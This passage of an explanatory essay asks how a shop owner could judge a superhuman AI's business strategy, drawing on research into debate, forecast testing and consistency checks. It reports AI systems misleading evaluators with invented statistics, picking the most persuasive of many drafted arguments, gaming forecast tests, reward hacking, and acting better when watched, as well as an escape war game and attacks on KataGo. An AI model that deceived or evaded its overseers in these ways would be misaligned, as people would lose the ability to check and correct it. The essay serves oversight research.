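The evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes. The trained model made fewer of the errors that people usually look for, and its code was harder to read, so the evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. In the reading task, the trained model defended wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotation and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. If the owner always checks a proposal for missing costs, a system that learns from her approval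 will probably start by including those costs, whether or not the plan is any good.

These were small models, and a three-minute limit is harsh. In a later experiment, though, people with little knowledge of AI trusted deliberately misleading explanations, which suggests that the weakness is not limited to one kind of task. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, their models misled people far less often.

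Their figures also show that a convincing argument can be weak evidence that an answer is correct. In the best case, where evaluators accepted every correct answer, the first kind of reward would have left them accepting correct answers 1.5 times as often as wrong ones, down from 2.4 times before training. Someone who began with a 50 percent belief in an answer should then have moved to 71 percent if convinced by the untrained model, but only to 61 percent if convinced by the trained one, even though the trained model's arguments were more persuasive.

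A system can get a similar effect without further training if it can predict the owner's reactions. Suppose she accepts only one in ten bad arguments. If the system drafts 20 independent arguments for a bad plan, there is about an 88 percent chance that she would accept at least one of them. The system shows her the one she is most likely to accept, and she doesn't know about the other 19.

Reading the system's private reasoning would help the owner, but perhaps least when the system is drifting. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that a model's written reasoning becomes harder to monitor when its reward fails to capture what its designers wanted, and such a reward can be where drift begins. MONA does not remove the problem either, since it rewards a system for the owner's approval of each step.

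### Tests an explanation should pass

Since feeling convinced is such weak evidence, the owner should ask what an explanation enables her to do. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model teach a person one of its concepts through conversation, examples and quizzes. An evaluator would then test whether the person can apply the concept to new cases as the model does. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* sets a similar standard for scientific discoveries, requiring that people who have learned from the AI be able to solve problems or predict observations that they couldn't before.

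The warehouse owner could read the explanation and then predict which of two offers the system will accept in each of its next 20 choices. If she guessed, she would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time. An assistant who has seen the system's past decisions but not the explanation should predict the same 20 choices. If the owner gets 16 right and the assistant gets 15, she has learned almost nothing from the explanation.

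The choices should also distinguish the goal she hopes the system has from the one she fears. A system seeking profit and one seeking size would both choose a large cold store that earns $90,000 a year over a small one that earns $60,000. If the small store earns $90,000 and the large one $60,000, only the system seeking profit would choose the small one. A system that recognized the test could also choose the small store to keep her trust, so she should use real decisions and not announce which ones she is scoring.

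She should also ask about the alternatives. Schut and colleagues found AlphaZero's concepts by comparing its plan with those it rejected, and the owner can ask why the system prefers the warehouse to renting cold rooms by the month. If it answers that rents will rise, a copy of the system given a forecast of falling rents should change its recommendation. If the copy still recommends the warehouse, rents weren't the real reason, or weren't the only one.

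An explanation should also include a result that would show the plan had failed. Before she signs, the system could specify one, such as fewer than 25 restaurants renting space by the end of June, and say what the company would do then. A vague promise of growing demand for chilled goods would be consistent with almost any result in June. The test must also address her worry. A system pursuing size might fill the warehouse by charging less than the space costs to run, so she should ask for a minimum profit as well as a number of customers.

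Finally, she can measure how easily she is fooled by borrowing the sneaky role from Kirchner and colleagues. Someone collects 20 old proposals from her shops, ten that worked and ten that failed, and has an AI system write the most persuasive case it can for each. If she approves eight of the good ones and six of the bad ones, being convinced should raise her confidence in a plan only from 50 percent to 57 percent. Her own system shouldn't write the cases, because it could deliberately argue weakly for the bad proposals and make her overestimate her judgment. Even an accurate score would be based on proposals about pans and prices, which she understands far better than refrigeration.

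## Can results stand in for understanding?

If the owner of the kitchenware shops can't rely on explanations of the warehouse, she could judge it by its results. Medicine often works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't certain why lithium steadies mood. According to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, the US Food and Drug Administration will approve a drug that is safe and shows some benefit even if nobody knows how it works. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs the agency approved from 2013 to 2023, and for 12 of the 424 its European counterpart approved.

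Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting a good explanation. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted that theory. About half the drugs that enter the last stage of trials fail there, usually despite a theory of why they should work.

Unlike a drug, which can't respond to being tested, the owner's system might do better while she is watching. Each strategy it proposes may also be unlike the ones before, whereas each pill is the same as the last.

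### Ideas that looked better on paper

Research on AI-generated ideas directly compares judging a plan in advance with judging its results. In an earlier study, experts read research proposals without knowing who had written them and rated an AI agent's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out one randomly assigned idea each. The agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had produced 24 of these, and people had produced 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their ideas and wrote short papers, which 58 experts reviewed blind.

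| Average rating, 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Even the novelty rating of the AI ideas fell by a point, although the researchers had changed only details such as datasets, not the core method. Reviewers of the papers could see whether a method had worked, which reviewers of the proposals had often assumed it would, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. An idea's ratings as a proposal and as a paper were mostly only weakly correlated.

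The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every rating, but the evidence that the AI ideas ended up worse is weak. When each idea was given one average score, none of the human ideas' leads after execution was statistically significant, so Si and colleagues could not confirm the hypothesis they had registered. The ideas were all about prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the drop may be smaller or larger for today's systems and for business plans.

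The way the ideas were selected may explain part of the drop. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that the agent started from 4,000 seed ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament. Picking the best-looking of thousands of ideas favors those that look better than they are, as a search over business plans favors those with inflated forecasts. The owner should therefore put little weight on how original the warehouse plan looks to her advisers before anyone has tried it.

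### A cold room and ten shops

Under the legibility rule, she had to refuse even the six-month cold room for $15,000, because she didn't know what it was for. If she judges by results, she can accept it as the first stage of a trial. Suppose the system predicts that the cold room will raise profits at the shops it serves. She picks ten of her forty shops at random for the cold room to serve, so that the system can't choose shops that were about to do well anyway, and uses the other thirty as a control group.

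After six months, the average monthly profit of the ten shops has risen from $30,000 to $33,000. The control shops' average has risen from $30,000 to $32,000, so the cold room accounts for at most $1,000 of the increase. Even that may be luck, because if changes in profit typically vary by $4,000 from shop to shop, chance alone would produce a gap of $1,000 or more about a quarter of the time.

She should take her figures from the bank and from a stocktaker she hires, because the system could overvalue stock to make its own accounts look good. She should use the results only to decide what happens to the plan. Training the system on them would restore the incentive that MONA removes by excluding outcomes.

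She also has to decide in advance when the trial will end. Suppose a worthless plan is equally likely to gain or lose $1,000 each week. It has a 75 percent chance of being ahead at the end of at least one of the first ten weeks, so a system that could choose when to stop could usually report a profit. The stopping rule should also cover harm. Investigators ended one large trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because people at high risk of lung cancer were getting cancer and dying more often with the supplements than without them.

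Some strategies work only at full scale. If the warehouse is profitable only as one of twenty commitments, the cold-room trial may fail even though the full plan would have succeeded. A trial can also alert rivals. Even a successful trial doesn't show that the system will behave as well once it has a nine-year lease and much more money to spend.

### 620 decisions

The owner might prefer to judge the system by its whole record. Suppose a manager with no special skill gets half of all difficult decisions right, and the system gets 55 percent right. She wants at most a 5 percent chance of crediting an unskilled system with skill, and an 80 percent chance of recognizing the skill if it exists. The number of decisions she needs is

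*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 616,

or about 620. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent, and 0.05 is the difference she hopes to detect. She would credit the system with skill if at least 331 of 620 decisions turned out well.

At one strategic decision a month, that would take almost 52 years. A bigger advantage would show sooner, after about 153 decisions for a system that was right 60 percent of the time and 37 for one that was right 70 percent of the time. But if she had to measure the human success rate instead of assuming it was 50 percent, telling 55 percent from 50 percent would take about 1,230 decisions by the system and another 1,230 by people.

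The formula requires independent decisions, but the 40,000 prices the system changes each night are not independent, because prices in the same shop tend to succeed or fail together. If each of the forty shops has 1,000 prices and the results within a shop have a correlation of just 0.1, the 40,000 prices provide about as much evidence as 400 independent decisions. If every shop relies on the same demand forecast, they provide even less.

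A merger or a war plan produces only one result. If a skilled planner succeeds 55 percent of the time and an unskilled one 50 percent, a single success is only 1.1 times as likely with the skilled planner. An owner who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the planner was skilled should raise it to about 52 percent after that success. A commander can rehearse parts of a war plan, such as moving supplies, but can't test the whole plan in a small, reversible war first.

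Counting successes also leaves out how large the failures are. A record of 620 decisions without a disaster is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a disaster rate as high as one in 207 decisions. If one disaster would cost the owner her $20 million company, the expected loss could still be almost $97,000 per decision.

### When early results mislead

Some good strategies look like failures for a long time, as Diplodocus's did when it abandoned England in Diplomacy. Suppose the warehouse will lose $10,000 a month for 18 months and then earn $25,000 a month, recovering its losses in month 26. A bad plan that loses $10,000 a month forever would produce the same accounts for the first 18 months.

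Delayed costs can make a losing plan look profitable in a short trial. The system could start selling ten-year guarantees on pans. If it sells 5,000 at $20 each, a one-year trial shows $100,000 of extra income. If claims over the ten years average $45 per guarantee, the plan eventually loses $125,000. The owner could require the system to set money aside for future claims, but somebody would have to estimate them, and she may not think to ask about a cost she has never encountered.

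She could wait longer, but a trial that lasts as long as the lease can't help her decide whether to sign it. She needs something she can check earlier, such as a forecast.

### How to pass a test while knowing nothing

The system can make hundreds of forecasts a month, and a long record of accurate ones looks like good evidence that it knows what it is doing. Economists have proved theorems about how far to trust such a record when the forecaster wants to pass the test.

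A common test of a forecaster is calibration. Of the events given a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent should happen, and likewise for every other percentage. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone with no knowledge of the events can pass this test by choosing forecasts partly at random.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives the simpler example of a test that compares the average forecast with the share of events that happened. An ignorant forecaster starts by saying 50 percent. After that, he compares the sum of his forecasts with the number of events so far. If the number of events is higher, he says 100 percent, and if the sum of his forecasts is higher, he says 0 percent. The two totals never differ by more than half an event, so after 100 forecasts his average is within half a percentage point of the actual share, whatever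 happened.

The owner would soon notice a forecaster who swung between total certainties, and she would set a harder test. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no harder test will keep out every ignorant forecaster if three conditions hold:

- The test rarely rejects someone who reports the true odds, whatever those odds are.
- It uses only the events so far and the forecasts the expert actually made about them.
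- The forecaster knows what the test is.

If a true expert has a 95 percent chance of passing such a test, an ignorant person can bring their own chance as close to 95 percent as they like, however events turn out. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) summarizes an earlier version of this result, which Sandroni proved in 2003.

You can see why in a guessing game. An opponent hides a coin under a cup, and you guess whether it shows heads. If you knew how often she chose heads, you could be right at least half the time. Even without knowing, you can flip your own coin to decide, and you will be right half the time whatever she does.

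The proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and the world. If he knew the odds that events follow, he could report them and pass the test 95 percent of the time. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, then implies that one random mix of forecasts does almost as well against every possible course of events, even if he never learns the odds.

Fines don't help either. If a forecaster who fails must pay $1 million, a true expert with a 5 percent chance of failing would want at least $50,000 to take the test. An ignorant forecaster would take it for barely more than that, even when judging the deal by its worst case.

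A good record usually comes from real knowledge when the forecaster isn't trying to game the test. Most human bluffers couldn't calculate the mix of forecasts needed to pass a difficult test. A superhuman system would be much more capable of doing that, and of guessing which test the owner had in mind.

### Ways around the theorems

Each way around the problem breaks one of the conditions. The owner could accept only forecasts of at least 60 percent or at most 40 percent. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that their theorem doesn't cover this case. Suppose she asks for 1,000 such forecasts and requires that the outcome rated more likely happen in at least 550 of them. Someone who knew the true odds would average at least 600 and almost certainly pass, while someone guessing at events that behaved like coin flips would average 500 and almost certainly fail. But she would also turn away an honest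 expert whenever the true odds are even.

Other restrictions on the forecaster's theory of the world also work. Sandroni and Shmaya built a test for theories in which the order of events doesn't affect their probability. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010), the expert must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction. For the kinds of theories statisticians normally use, an informed expert passes this test and an uninformed one can't manipulate it.

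The owner could also ask for all the system's predictions at the start. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) considers an expert who hands over a complete theory before any data arrive, including what he would predict after every possible run of events. A bluffer then can't adjust his forecasts as events unfold. She can't read a complete theory of the restaurant trade, but she can ask what the system would predict for December if fewer than ten restaurants had rented space by June.

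Keeping the test secret helps too, because no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing all the reasonable tests at once.

The most practical solution is to compare the adviser with a rival. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves that a simple test can identify which of two experts is informed, in a fixed time and to any precision. Suppose one adviser gives each of 100 events a 70 percent chance, another gives each a 50 percent chance, and 70 of them happen. Each event that happens multiplies the odds that the first adviser is the informed one by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each that doesn't multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. After all 100 events, the odds have grown about 3,700-fold.

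This works only if one of the two knows the odds. If neither does, the owner learns only which was less wrong. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a related result in which the uninformed expert's forecasts may instead end up close to the informed one's, in which case the owner would lose little by listening to either. Like most of the evidence on Goldman's list, though, all these tests measure an expert's knowledge and don't show whose interests the expert serves.

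### KataGo and the ring of stones

A genuine track record may not cover the situation the owner cares about. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human, and volunteers have generated more than 95 million training games with it. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo in over 97 percent of games, with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

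Researchers trained an attacker against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo, so it learned to exploit KataGo's weaknesses instead of learning to play Go well. An early version got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked that method with a simple rule and trained again. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 72 percent of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Human experts learned the method and used it without a computer's help.

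The attacker itself loses to amateurs. Someone who hired Go players on their record against KataGo would have chosen it over any human champion.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the updated program defended well against the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that repair and two of their own by training new attackers against each. The figures below are for a KataGo that examines about 65,000 positions per move, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level. The December 2023 figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

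| Repair | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | 27% |
| The same, May 2024 network | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

The new attackers mostly used variations on the ring, which people can defend against about as easily as the original. After nine rounds, the program beat every earlier attacker in the series almost every time, so it had an excellent record against known attacks when it met the next attacker. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little effort, and that most of the effort goes into finding the attacks.

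*ResTNet* (2024) reports that another repair, a hybrid network, significantly reduced the original attack's average success rate from 70.44 percent, but Tseng and colleagues say the design is still vulnerable. KataGo's developers have released stronger networks since these tests, most recently in April 2026. According to KataGo's website, its ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only one another.

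Ordinary opponents rarely build the ring. If they did so once in 10,000 games and KataGo always lost, its win rate would fall by a hundredth of a percentage point. A rival who knew the trick could use it in every game. The owner's system may have a similar weakness, perhaps a predictable response to a certain kind of offer from a supplier. Two years of good results wouldn't reveal it if no supplier had made that kind of offer. She could pay a specialist to look for such weaknesses before a competitor finds them.

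### Forecasts on file before she signs

The owner can apply these lessons before she signs the lease by having the system register its forecasts with her lawyer. Each forecast should give a probability, a date and an outside source that will show whether it came true, such as a bank statement. The system then can't change its predictions later or announce only the ones that came true.

She can score each forecast by the square of its error, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If a system's actual estimate is 80 percent, its expected score is 0.16 if it reports 80 percent, 0.20 if it reports 100 percent and 0.25 if it hedges at 50 percent, so it does best by reporting its actual estimate. She should ask a rival adviser the same questions, because a low score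 may only mean that the questions were easy.

Registered forecasts are most useful for a strategy that will look like a failure at first. The system could predict the early losses, along with at least 15 customers by month 6 and 40 by month 12. Suppose a good plan would have an 80 percent chance of reaching each target, whether or not it reached the other, and a bad plan a 20 percent chance. Reaching both would then be as strong evidence as two independent endorsements from advisers who are right 80 percent of the time. It would raise the owner's confidence that the plan is good from 50 to 94 percent, half a year before the warehouse is due to make any money. She would need someone other than the system to estimate how often bad plans reach such targets, and she would have to check that the system hadn't reached them by giving the space away.

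She or an outside adviser should also write most of the questions, since a drifting system could choose events it expected to forecast well and leave out those she would object to. She might ask how much cash the company will have after two years, what it would cost to leave the lease, and how many contracts the system will sign without her. If the answers are honest and she dislikes them, she can refuse before signing. She will discover false answers only when the forecast dates arrive, so she should insist on the right to leave the lease after two years and set the most important dates before then.

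## Can other AI systems judge the strategy for the principals?

A second AI system as capable as the owner's might spot a false forecast before she signs the lease, because it could follow reasoning that she can't. But if she only asked it for a verdict, she would be trusting another system she can't judge. Researchers who study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI that is better at a task than its supervisors, look for ways to use such help without just trusting any adviser's answer.

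### How a debate works

One of the main proposals is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described in *AI safety via debate* as a game between two AI systems with a human judge. Both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, each trying to expose the weakest point in the other's case, and the judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so neither system gains by letting the other's errors pass.

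"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a traveler who asks two AI debaters where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveler then only has to check how long an expedited passport takes. The debate doesn't cover Bali's beaches or its weather in February, but Alice would have used a better objection if she had known one. So a single line of argument between strong opponents is evidence about the arguments they left out.

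Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say researchers must test whether it is. They mainly wanted to use debate in training, so that systems would learn that honest arguments win and could later answer without an opponent. The owner could also hold a debate before each major decision.

### What perfect debaters could settle

A judge who can do only quick calculations can confirm an answer that comes with a short proof, such as two numbers that multiply to give 8,633. Irving and colleagues proved that if two perfect debaters argue in front of her, the same judge can in principle settle any problem in a much larger class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes.

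Their method for counting prime numbers shows how, and it would also work for a stock count. Suppose the owner's system values the stock in her forty shops at $8 million, while a rival system values it at $7.5 million. Each shop has 1,000 products, so the full list has 40,000 entries. Each system gives a value for each half of the list, and because their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. They then split that half, and so on. After at most 16 splits, they reach one product in one shop that they disagree about, and an employee can count it.

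The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge gets the last small question right. Irving and colleagues' method also requires the debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. Their way of checking a long simulation fails if chance affects the steps, as it would in any forecast of the restaurant trade. They call the comparison with complexity theory an analogy, and they worry that human judges may just keep their existing beliefs.

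Later work removed some of these assumptions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that allow for chance. An honest side can win them with a manageable amount of computation, even if its opponent has vastly more, but the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that people could judge.

Debates that break a question into parts have another weakness, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can divide an easy question into claims so difficult that nobody can find the false one, even when both sides know that one of them is false. This happened in early experiments without anyone planning it.

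In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of debate to deal with flaws hidden so well that neither side can find them. One system, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only says how probable each claim is. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden such a flaw, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of the claims, and the prover can't show that any particular probability is wrong. An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the researchers found and fixed.

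Under the new rules, some true arguments also lose. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Suppose the warehouse pays off only if twenty separate commitments all succeed. If each has a 98 percent chance, the plan has a 67 percent chance, but at 96 percent each, that falls to 44 percent. The system might be right about the 98 percent and still lose the debate. For an owner who fears hidden harm more than lost profit, wrongly rejecting a good plan is probably better than wrongly approving a harmful one.

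### A debate about the warehouse

Suppose the owner asks whether to sign the nine-year lease, and her system recommends signing while a rival system recommends against it. The rival skips most of the several hundred pages and disputes one number. The plan needs 40 restaurant customers, and the owner's system is counting on 25 that have written letters of interest. The system produces the letters. The rival replies that 12 of them come from a restaurant group that has its own cold store. The owner's system responds that the group sold that store in the spring, and the owner looks up the sale in the property register.

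If there was no sale, she has caught her system making a false statement about something important. If there was a sale, the plan has survived the best attack the rival could find, though how much that tells her depends on how good the rival is. In a debate, the rival can also raise her worry about the system's goals. It might point out that the warehouse is three times larger than the forecasts require, which she can check with a floor plan.

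But some disputes depend on facts she can't look up, such as what cold storage will rent for in year six. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if no one ever reveals the coin. Debaters also can't tell her how much profit she would give up for her staff if she has never decided. Advisers that are supposed to oppose each other might also collude.

### Judges who know less and judges who are weaker

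In most of the encouraging experiments from 2023 and 2024, the debaters had read a long passage, and the judge had to answer a question about it without seeing it. Debate helped, partly because the debaters could quote the passage. When judges could see everything, they did not consistently do better with debate than they did alone. Like the judges who couldn't see the passage, the owner hasn't seen all the system's data, but she also couldn't assess the plan if she had.

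*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies judges who can see everything but are less capable than the model they judge. The stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged the answer. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings, where the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing right answers and the judge checked its objections, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so the owner might get most of the benefit from one good critic.

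*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on human judges. Its experiments had 507 participants and covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single adviser argued for one statement, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be chance.

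The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a correct belief about the general topic and half with a mistaken one. Debate improved their answers, but only to modestly better than a coin flip. Weighted voting among several judges did better, reaching 65.3 percent accuracy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that fall was not statistically significant.

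Very weak judges may do better if the advisers cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they reached consensus. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3 percent on average but lowered those of stronger judges by about 3 percent.

Debate has also begun to work as a training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training with an answer key reached 77.3 percent. But the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words,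 because critics that could write at length won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right.

### Wider gaps between judge and debater

The owner's system may one day be much further ahead of her than these debaters were of their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models of different strengths play games in which one tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games in eleven on average. For a gap of that size, they estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a judge who flipped a coin. The estimated success rates in the other games ranged from about 9 to 14 percent.

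These estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one. One hopeful result was that more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no better at fooling them.

None of the debate experiments tests a long-range strategy. The researchers could score the judges only because they knew the right answers or could compute them, and nobody can do that for a nine-year lease. The closest test is a war game that Engels and colleagues ran, in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A language model narrated the events and decided who had won. But everyone knew from the start that the AI was hostile, whereas the owner wants to find out whether theirs is. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is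 no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Catching a system in a contradiction

The owner can also look for errors without an opponent or a known right answer. If a system gives two answers that can't both be true, at least one is wrong, and she doesn't have to know which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested this approach on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

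Rotating or reflecting a chess board can't change who is winning if there are no pawns and no castling, but it changed the chess program Leela's score by more than 0.25 in 0.6 percent of 200,000 such positions. A program's score should also barely change after it plays the move it rates best. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68 percent to zero after its own recommended move, which was a blunder. Letting the program search eight times as many positions removed most of the failures. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times more large contradictions than random sampling did.

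Language models of the time did much worse. GPT-4 often gave an event and its opposite probabilities that added up to far more or less than 100 percent. When Fluri and colleagues prompted it to consider both questions together, serious violations of this kind fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent of cases, but its answers to reworded questions became slightly less consistent. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5, playing a judge, refused bail and then granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

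The owner could put similar questions to fresh copies of her system, which can't remember each other's answers. If one copy approves the lease at $600,000 a year, another shouldn't reject the same lease at $550,000. The advice should stay the same when she removes the company's name or shuffles the order of the forecasts. She can also check whether the system's probabilities are consistent. Suppose it gives a 30 percent chance that interest rates will rise, and estimates that the warehouse has an 80 percent chance of making money if they do and 90 percent if they don't. The overall chance must be 87 percent. If a fresh copy gives 95, she has found a mistake somewhere in the case for the lease.

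A system can pass all these checks while pursuing the wrong goal. A chess program built to lose could give mirrored positions identical scores, and a system that wants the company to be as large as possible could prefer the bigger warehouse however she words the question. The checks are more likely to catch a system that is hiding its goal, because it has to keep its false answers consistent across hundreds of separate conversations. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might expose lies for this reason, but they didn't test the idea. They also warn that a model that passes shouldn't be trusted absolutely.

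### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The main objection to relying on AI reviewers is that they may share the errors of the system they are reviewing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when different companies had built them.

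Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself and underrates more accurate ones. The judge treats its own answers as correct, so when a better model correctly answers a question the judge gets wrong, the judge marks that answer wrong. Such a reviewer would flag departures from its own opinions, and so would penalize the owner's system for the skill she is paying for. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

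More reviewers would help much more if their errors were unrelated. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that voters are each right more often than not and err independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The panel's majority vote was 72.0 percent accurate, while its best member alone was 71.8 percent accurate. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent by majority vote. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

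A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

votes. Independence requires ρ to be zero. At Kohli's figure of 0.39, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an even higher correlation among newer models from three competing companies, and *SynthAVE* (2026) measured it for a panel that labels products for online shops.

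| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 21 judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

For the owner, this removes much of the value of a second opinion. If she starts out 50 percent confident in the warehouse and each adviser is right 80 percent of the time, one endorsement would raise her confidence to 80 percent. A second would raise it to 94 percent if the advisers' errors were independent, but only to 85 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.56.

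A panel whose members share errors can still be useful. The product-labeling panel did better than any of its members. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to decide from an agent's code and reported score whether it had earned the result or gamed the test. The panel missed 33 of 505 confirmed hacks and raised no false alarms on 102 honest submissions. An owner wants to draw the same distinction between skill and cheating. However, the honest submissions were reference solutions and ordinary work, with no sign that any used a method as strange to the reviewers as the warehouse is to the owner. Other AI models had confirmed which results were hacks, so the count leaves out any trick that fooled both groups.

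Debate needs opponents of equal strength. Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of one model, but these would have the same blind spots. Choosing equally strong models from different companies may not help much, since Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors were about as correlated across companies as within one. Their mixed panel gained its extra votes from weaker models that made different mistakes, though the three leading models alone were still slightly more accurate. The owner might therefore let two strong systems argue, and have someone who doesn't share their training, such as a refrigeration engineer, answer the small question on which the debate ends.
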